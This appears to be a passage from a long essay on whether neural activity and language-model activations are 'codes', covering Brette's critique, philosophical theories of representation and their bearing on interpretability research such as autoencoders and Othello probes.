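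Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known directions. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them to make each data point. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of entries and the correct number of active entries per point. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the directions, and one of the three found 3 out of 3,200. With so many entries in so small a space, an autoencoder can apparently come fairly close to most points without using the directions that produced them.

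The fourth type, TopK, allows the same number of active entries for every point, and it found 99.9 per cent of the directions. The researchers then made some directions much more common than others, as they are in real models. The most common could occur in about 6 per cent of the points and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four types now explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the directions and the others between 7 and 9 per cent, and nearly all of those they found were among the most common. Learning a direction that occurs once in 300,000 points barely reduces an autoencoder's average error.

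## Arguments about meaning: whether a code needs a reader

Jonas and Kording could check their results because engineers had decided what each signal in the chip was for, which nobody has done for a brain or for the activations of a trained network. Brette's most ambitious argument against neural codes starts from this difference. He accepts that neural activity corresponds to the world, but denies that the brain itself could learn anything about the world from this correspondence.

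### The argument from a missing reader

Suppose you sit in a windowless room and watch a dial that moves between 0 and 100. Unknown to you, a wire connects it to a thermometer outside. The dial corresponds perfectly to the temperature, but you learn only that the dial is at 40. The label "temperature" would help, but only because you already know what temperature is.

Brette, in *On the notion of information in neuroscience*, makes the same point about neurons: information only makes sense in conjunction with a particular observer. He notes that others had said so before him, including deCharms and Zador in a review from 2000. His argument against codes as representations can be set out in five steps:

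1. A code informs only someone who knows what its signals refer to.
2. A brain has only its own activity. It has no separate view of the world with which to find out what that activity refers to.
3. If neural activity informs the brain by being a code, then some part of the brain must be a reader that already knows what the signals refer to.
4. This knowledge is itself a representation of the world. If it is another code, it needs another reader, and so on without end.
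5. Codes therefore cannot explain how a brain represents anything.

In his reply to the commentaries, Brette quotes Mirski and Bickhard's version of the fourth step. They argue that an interpreter must already know both ends of the correspondence and the correspondence itself, which leads to "an infinite regress of interpretive homunculi", little people in the head who would each need another inside. They call the view that representations are codes "encodingism".

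The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to hold that codes are representations has to reject one of them. The first is the weakest. It is clearly true of the person watching the dial, but it is less clear that a neuron has to know anything to respond correctly to a signal.

### A perfectly compressed message

In his paradox of efficient coding, Brette argues that the brain could learn little from a code alone. Barlow proposed that sensory relays recode their messages to remove redundancy, the predictable part of a signal. Brette objects that a perfectly compressed message looks random to a receiver without the code.

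Suppose that an animal's eye reports one of four events at a time, with the following probabilities.

| Event | Probability | Simple code | Compressed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| Leaf | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| Fly | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| Hawk | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

The simple code always uses two digits. The compressed code uses an average of

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 digits

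which equals the entropy of the events, so no code can do better on average. A receiver who has the table can divide 011010 into 0, 110 and 10, and read "nothing, fly, leaf".

If the events are independent, a receiver without the table sees a sequence in which 0 and 1 are equally likely at every position, whatever came before. It looks like a series of coin tosses, and no amount of further study would reveal the code. If the four events were sun, cloud, rain and snow, with the same probabilities, the sequence would have the same statistics. With the simple code, the receiver could at least notice that the first digit of each pair is 0 three times out of four.

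The paradox applies fully only to a perfect code. Barlow's relays were supposed to save impulses, not digits, so their output would be mostly silent and wouldn't resemble coin tosses. Real neurons also leave plenty of redundancy in their signals. Even so, redundancy doesn't establish what a signal refers to. A receiver of the simple code could work out that one message is common and two are rare, but not that the rare ones mean "fly" and "hawk". Compression removes patterns from which a receiver might learn how events are related, but the uncompressed signals didn't identify those events either.

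The most direct reply is that the animal doesn't need to infer what the messages mean. Its wiring could send 0 and 10 to no muscle, 110 to the muscles that strike at prey, and 111 to those that make it run for cover. The wiring replaces the table, and nothing inside the animal has to know that 111 means "hawk". This works equally well whether or not the messages are compressed. Natural selection can explain the wiring's origin, because animals that struck at 111 would have left fewer descendants.

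This reply refutes the first premise as a claim about responding to signals, but it leaves a problem for animals whose codes change. Brette gives the example of sensory neurons, many of which fire less as a constant stimulus continues. Researchers sometimes describe this decline as a way of transmitting more information, but an observer gains information from it only if they know how the code has changed. If 20 spikes meant a dim light a minute ago and mean a bright one now, wiring that always responds to 20 spikes in the same way will make mistakes. Anyone who thinks the brain reads such a code has to explain how downstream neurons adjust to the change when they have no other access to the light.

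### What an iguana can learn by moving

Brette's alternative is that an animal builds information from relations between its sensory signals and its own actions. He illustrates the idea with an iguana. Suppose that the iguana sees a fly, whose image falls on some part of its retina. If the iguana turns its eye to the right, the image shifts to the left. In the simplest case,

new position of the image = old position − size of the turn

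To illustrate, if the fly's image is 10 degrees to the right of centre, turning the eye 10 degrees to the right will centre it. The iguana can discover this rule by moving its eye and registering what happens, without labels for "fly", "right" or "10 degrees". It can also discover that the image sometimes moves when the eye has not turned, such as when the fly moves.

The iguana can use the rule to make predictions, and its own senses can show when one is wrong. The person in the windowless room had no such check. In a code defined by an experimenter's table, only the experimenter can tell when a signal is mistaken. Brette compares the iguana's learning to the way scientists build knowledge. When Schultz and Gava objected that information "cannot be built", Brette replied that they were thinking of Shannon's kind of information, which processing can only preserve or reduce. The iguana learns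 a rule it can use next time without increasing the mutual information between its retina and the fly.

This is a plausible account of how an animal could learn from signals without labels, but it still requires a code in the technical sense. The iguana can apply the rule only if something inside it varies with the position of the image, and an observer could decode the position from that variation. The rule also leaves open whether the activity refers to flies, images of flies or the animal's own future signals, because a simulated fly that moved correctly whenever the iguana turned its eye would produce the same relations between signals and actions.

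Santoro, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind reached a similar view of what codes leave out, though they were concerned with building intelligent systems. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), they call the coding metaphor an insufficient guide. An agent's decisions determine what it sees next, so it has no fixed set of stimuli to encode. They also point out that the designers of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, specified its goals, how it plans and how it learns without relying on considerations of neural coding.

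Codes may still help explain AlphaGo, even though its designers didn't need them to build it. Santoro and colleagues allow for such analysis afterwards, and mention that networks trained to navigate developed units resembling grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places. But they argue that the codes in such examples resulted from the training objective and the architecture, so an explanation should start with those.

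A language model that has only learned to predict text is an awkward case for the iguana account. Its signals have rich relations to each other, but during that training its outputs don't affect its later inputs. If relations to action are essential, its activations don't represent anything in Brette's sense until the model starts to act, for example when developers train it to use software and it receives the results of its commands. That distinction would be strange if the same activations had already been guiding the same predictions.

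### Codes for the experimenter and codes for the neuron

Several commentators on Brette's article accepted that neuroscientists often describe what an experimenter can decode, but thought a better notion of code could survive his criticism.

de-Wit, Ekroll and Schwarzkopf (2019), in *Is information theory, or the assumptions that surround it, holding back neuroscience?*, wanted researchers to ask instead what the brain might be able to decode. Brette answered, much as Perkel and Bullock had, that neurons don't restore the original message and so don't literally decode anything. But this is mostly an objection to the word. If one asks instead which differences in the activity could make a difference to later neurons, de-Wit and colleagues' proposal makes sense without any inner reader.

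Cao and Rathkopf (2019) draw a different distinction in *Modest and immodest neural codes*. Immodest codes are those neuroscientists attribute to the signals they study, such as a code for the tilt of a bar on a screen, while modest codes are ones that neurons might learn themselves. Cao and Rathkopf think Brette's arguments work only against immodest codes, but they also expect modest codes to improve explanations only a little.

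A single neuron receives chemical signals from other neurons and could learn that one pattern of input tends to precede another, but it never encounters a bar or a screen. In an earlier paper, *A teleosemantic approach to information in the brain* (2012), Cao argued that a receiver of meaning must be able to gain something from its environment by responding to signals, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. She concluded that single neurons meet these conditions weakly at best, and that representing the outside world takes a receiver on the scale of the whole organism, which would make the animal itself the code's reader.

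The psychologist Randy Gallistel defended codes more boldly. He described perception as communication between the world and the brain, and argued that the brain must perform arithmetic on the symbols it receives. His example was an animal that navigates by the sun. To fly due east (90 degrees) when the sun is at 120 degrees, it has to keep the sun 30 degrees to its right. Later, when the sun is at 200 degrees, it has to keep the sun 110 degrees to its right. An animal that holds its course all day behaves as if it were subtracting its course from the sun's bearing. Gallistel inferred that its brain must do this subtraction, and so must encode both angles.

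Brette objected that the evidence is entirely about behaviour, so it shows only that the animal acts as if it subtracted one angle from another. He seems right about the format of the neural activity, since the behaviour doesn't show that some neurons' firing rates stand for the two angles and that other neurons subtract them. But we can still learn something about the brain from the behaviour, because something in the animal must differ when the time of day or the intended course calls for a different angle, or it couldn't choose the correct one.

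Brette's best example of the danger comes from research on hearing. Many mammals locate high-pitched sounds largely by the difference in level between the two ears. Researchers therefore expected to find neurons that encode this difference, and they found neurons in the brainstem whose firing rate varied with it. This was the standard account for decades. In 2018, Franken and colleagues found that these responses were real but came from cells that were not the main route to a later reader. Researchers had missed the principal neurons, which send signals on to other areas and respond only briefly to sounds from the side.

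One might reply that science often advances through imperfect metaphors. Garson (2019), in *The origin of the coding metaphor in neuroscience*, traces the coding metaphor largely to Edgar Adrian, whose experiments with weights and muscles established the firing rate as a measure. Garson suggests that the metaphor fuelled Adrian's research, and that people should debate whether it is still useful rather than whether it is true. In Brette's account of Garson's argument, Adrian could hardly have asked how patterns of stimulation relate to patterns of spikes without thinking of codes, and the metaphor also let him ask what the activity is for.

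Brette doubts the first claim, because meteorologists study how rain depends on air pressure without mentioning codes. He accepts that biologists need to ask what activity is for, but not that they need codes to do so. He does accept the metaphor for the optic nerve, a bottleneck through which nearly all the signals flow in one direction, so it makes sense to ask how much noise and redundancy they contain. He objects to extending the metaphor to perception and thought, where it isn't clear that the properties supposedly transmitted, such as being a tree, exist as messages before the brain has done anything.

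### Loops, timing and bureaucrats

A spike acts on other neurons at a particular moment, and the resulting movements change what the senses receive. Brette argues that the coding metaphor turns this loop into a chain from stimulus to code to response.

The chain can leave out feedback, as the stretch reflex shows. When a muscle lengthens, a sensory neuron fires and excites another neuron, which makes the muscle contract. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a joint is 8 degrees from its resting angle and each round of the reflex corrects half of the remaining error. The error falls from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. If each round instead corrects two and a half times the error, the joint swings from 8 to −12, then to 18, and the swings keep growing. The sensory neuron could have the same tuning curve in both cases, so one has to study the whole loop to learn whether the reflex works.

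In *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, Barack and Jaegle (2019) defend dividing a system into parts and asking what each part does. They think Brette misdescribes the causal claims involved, because a series of one-way steps is compatible with a circular system. In the reflex, one can measure how strongly the sensory neuron responds to a change in angle, how strongly the second neuron responds to the first, and how much movement the muscle then produces. The product of these measurements is the 0.5 or 2.5 that determines whether the joint settles. An analysis in steps can therefore explain the loop, as long as it includes every step.

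Brette made two objections to this. First, neuroscientists normally use "encode" for the relation between a neuron and something in the outside world, which is not a step in the loop, rather than for the relation between one neuron and the next. Second, parts that work in pairs may not work together. He gives the example of three gears that all touch each other. Any two would turn freely, but the three are stuck, because if the first turns clockwise, the other two must both turn anticlockwise, which they can't do while touching each other.

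The gear example is weaker evidence for Brette's argument than he supposes. The explanation just given is an analysis by parts, since it used only a list of which gears touch and the rule that gears in contact turn in opposite directions. It does show that the list of connections is indispensable, and a collection of tuning curves doesn't include one.

His other example is more troubling for experimenters who rely on interventions. An office has 12 employees and 10 parking spaces. People who arrive early find a space, and so does anyone who switches to arriving earlier. An experimenter would therefore conclude from both correlation and intervention that arriving early causes success. But if everyone came an hour earlier, two people would still have nowhere to park. The effect of changing one person's arrival depends on what the others do, and an experiment that changes one part at a time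 will not reveal this. The experimenter would have to change all the employees' arrival times at once or count the spaces.

Brette calls the picture behind the coding metaphor a "bureaucratic model" of the brain. In this model, a bureaucrat looks at an image, fills in a form headed "orientation" and puts it on the next desk. A colleague later reads the form, applies a rule and fills in another. Reading a form doesn't change it, the delay doesn't matter, and nobody does anything until a form arrives. The only feedback is a superior's instruction to change the forms. Brette asks what happens when several superiors give conflicting instructions, or when the form has a space for the location of a sound but there are two sounds, or only the wind.

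Few neuroscientists would accept this as a description of the brain, and many study feedback and timing while still speaking of codes. But it is often an accurate description of an artificial network. In a single pass through a standard language model, each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers, and reading them doesn't change them. A computer could pause for an hour between two layers without affecting the output. Loops appear only when the model generates text, because each word it produces becomes part of the next input. Brette's objection about causal structure is therefore much weaker for codes in such a network than for codes in a brain.

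Brette allows that animals may have representations. A cat can turn its eyes towards the source of a 100-microsecond click after the sound has ended, so it can't simply be turning until its two ears receive equal signals. Something about the location must persist. He wants to explain this with processes that anticipate what would happen if the animal acted, and he cites Paul Cisek's term "pragmatic representations" for activity that mediates an animal's interaction with the world rather than describing the world. He admits that this view raises more questions than it answers.

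### Meaning without an inner reader

Philosophers have long looked for something that could fix what a state refers to without requiring anyone inside the system to know it. If they have succeeded, the third premise is false, so the regress never starts.

One family of theories explains a state's meaning by its effects and by history. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argued that a signal's meaning depends on its consumers, the mechanisms that respond to it. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance, and other bees fly off in a direction that depends on the dance. Over generations, these flights have fed the hive only when there was nectar in that direction, so on Millikan's theory the dance means that there is nectar there. The bees needn't understand this, and the dance can be wrong, for instance if the flowers have since been cut.

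This explains error, which correlation alone could not, but it doesn't always give the activity a single meaning. The standard example is activity in the frog's midbrain. Only catching food helped the frog's ancestors to survive, so Millikan's approach suggests that the activity means "food". Karen Neander, who also appealed to natural selection, gave more weight to what the cells are built to respond to, so her approach suggests that it means "something small, dark and moving".

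Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) extends the approach to functions that come from learning, and focuses on the correlation that explains the system's success. This could help settle whether a monkey's motion-sensitive neurons represent the motion of objects or of images on the retina. A monkey that learned to reach for moving objects often did so while moving its eyes. If its success depended on activity that tracked the object's motion even then, the object's motion explains that success.

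Because such theories rely on history, two physically identical systems can represent different things. The network that computes 3x + 2y could have learned to total the price of apples at 3 euros each and pears at 2, or to score a basketball game from the numbers of three-point and two-point shots. Its weights would be the same in both cases, and the same inputs would produce the same activations. On a theory like Millikan's or Shea's, x stands for the number of apples in the first case and the number of three-point shots in the second.

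*Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, makes the stronger claim that the effects of neural activity depend on its meaning, which comes from the history of the organism and its species. This claim needs careful wording, because the two networks give the same output for the same numbers. The difference in meaning therefore does not affect the next step. But history does explain why each network has its weights, and in that sense meaning can explain behaviour without adding a further force to the mechanism.

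Other philosophers think that a state represents by resembling its object, as a map does. Suppose a delivery robot has internal states for three towns, and the distances between these states are 2, 3 and 5. If the towns are 20, 30 and 50 kilometres apart, the robot can use the internal distances to decide how much to charge its battery. This would answer Brette's complaint that codes are unstructured and so can't represent relations, because the robot uses the relations between its states.

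But resemblance is easy to find. The same three states also resemble three appointments that are 2, 3 and 5 days apart. Defenders therefore require that the system exploit the resemblance, so that the robot's success depends on the distances between towns and not on the appointments. Marco Facchin argued in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021) that even demanding requirements like this fail to pick out representations. The challenge in his title comes from William Ramsey, who asked what a state does that makes it a representation and not just a cause. Facchin argues that simple detectors, such as the float in a toilet tank, can satisfy the same requirements as maps. If the float is only a cause, he would say the map is too.

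One could instead accept that the float is a very simple representation. But then the word "represents" does little to distinguish brains from plumbing, and one would need to say what a map allows that a float doesn't, such as letting the robot plan a route between two towns it has never travelled between.

Frances Egan argues that a computational theory describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes. On her view, contents such as "apples" or "edges" don't belong to the system itself but are a gloss that scientists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. In the example, the theory is that the network computes 3x + 2y, and "price of fruit" is the gloss. A different gloss would suit the basketball network. Richmond takes a related approach and asks, without first defining representation, what representational notions contribute to explanations in neuroscience.

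Egan's account avoids the regress because the reader is the scientist, who already knows what apples and edges are. But it also means that the activity doesn't stand for anything to the brain, which is a large part of Brette's case. In a podcast episode from Middlebrooks (2025), Egan said the issue at stake is whether philosophers and others are right to think that we have made a lot of progress in understanding mental capacities, consciousness and rational decisions. If the contents are a gloss, a long list of decoded properties is weaker evidence of such progress than it appears.

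### What a language model's states could mean

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns ideas from these debates into three criteria for when part of a language model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. One can test each criterion on the network that played Othello, for example.

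| Criterion | Test | Result for the Othello network |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe to predict the property | Nonlinear probes classified nearly all squares correctly |
| Use | Change or remove the information and see whether the outputs change | Editing a disc changed the moves that the network predicted |
| Misrepresentation | Give the activations the wrong value and see whether the system behaves as if it were right | The predictions fitted the edited board, not the board that the moves had produced |

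Harding's third criterion requires an edit to have a specific effect, such as making the network choose moves that are legal on some other particular board. Damage to a layer also changes the output, but it wouldn't do this. In the table, however, the researchers produced the error themselves, and errors that a network makes unaided would be more convincing. If the Othello network's narrow rules sometimes produce a wrong board, one could check whether its illegal moves would be legal on that board.

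Harding's criteria don't determine which property the activations represent. The researcher proposes a property and tests it, and with a sufficiently flexible probe, "black" and "white" would also have passed, as "mine" and "theirs" did. The criteria can rule out many claims that a network represents a given property, but when several related properties pass, the researcher needs a further argument about content to choose between them.

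That argument is harder to apply to language models because they learn from text. Iwan Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), argues that a resemblance between a model's activations and something in the world grounds representation only if it is exploited in a way that explains the model's success at a task. But a language model's task appears to be about text rather than the world.

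The latitude and longitude of places became easier to read in the later layers of the Pythia model, and its activations resemble a map of the Earth. But places near each other also tend to appear in similar texts, so the activations may equally resemble a pattern in the model's training data. That pattern seems to explain success at predicting the next word at least as directly as geography does. The case for geography would be stronger for a model that had learned to plan journeys and was rewarded only when travellers arrived, because a misleading pattern in the texts would then lead to failure.

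*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), which Williams wrote with other philosophers and computer scientists, applies the distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content to interpretability research. The vehicle is what does the representing, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents. Researchers use "feature" for both. Superposition is a claim about vehicles, since it concerns how many directions fit in a space. No calculation about how directions are packed together can support a claim about content, such as "this feature is about dogs."

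A correct label such as "Canberra" leaves out much of what people want to know about a model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes that researchers also look for propositional attitudes, which are relations to whole statements, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. If directions for "Canberra" and "capital" are both active, the model may be treating it as true that Canberra is the capital of Australia, considering the statement in order to reject it, or keeping track of what the user thinks. A dictionary entry for "Canberra" could be equally active in all three cases.

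Chalmers describes a goal he calls thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's attitudes. This would require principles for assigning statements to internal states. He considers principles based on the information a state carries and on how the system uses it. A probe for truth is a first step, but it can easily detect a relation between two concepts instead of the truth of a statement, as Laubrock's probe apparently did with cities and countries.

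### With every later layer on record

A neuroscientist who decodes the tilt of a bar from neural activity usually has to guess what later neurons do with that activity. An interpretability researcher can record every later layer of a network, and the weights specify exactly how each one responds. Several of Brette's objections are much weaker in this case.

One objection to calling neural activity a code is that an ideal observer relies on knowledge the system may not have, such as the loudness of a sound or when a trial begins. In a network, anything that affects how a later layer responds must be in its weights or in the activations that reach it, so a researcher can check whether the context that makes a signal unambiguous is available where it is needed. The researcher can also study the later layer directly as the actual reader, and so doesn't need to argue about whether a linear decoder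 imitates a reader well.

The regress of inner readers also stops, at least as a problem about how the system works. When the direction for "spider" leads a language model to answer 8, no unit has to know what a spider is, and no step requires an inner reader. Brette could accept this and still say that it describes causes and effects rather than representation. Evidence from later layers can show that activity is a code in the causal sense, but showing that it represents something also requires a theory of content.

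Complete access also doesn't guarantee understanding, as Jonas and Kording found with the microprocessor. The effect of one part may depend on many others, as with the employees in the parking lot, so testing each part of a network separately can mislead even a researcher who has recorded all of them.

Theories of meaning can differ over what a network's activity refers to even when they don't differ over any weight or activation. Suppose someone copies the basketball network and installs it in a shop, where it prices apples and pears correctly from the first day. If reference depends on training history, x still stands for three-point shots, at least until the network has been trained or kept in use because of its success with fruit. On Egan's account, x stands for apples as soon as that is the useful way to explain what the network does in the shop. A theory based on resemblance alone allows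 both readings, because the numbers match the fruit as well as they matched the shots. Further recordings from the network therefore can't decide between these theories.
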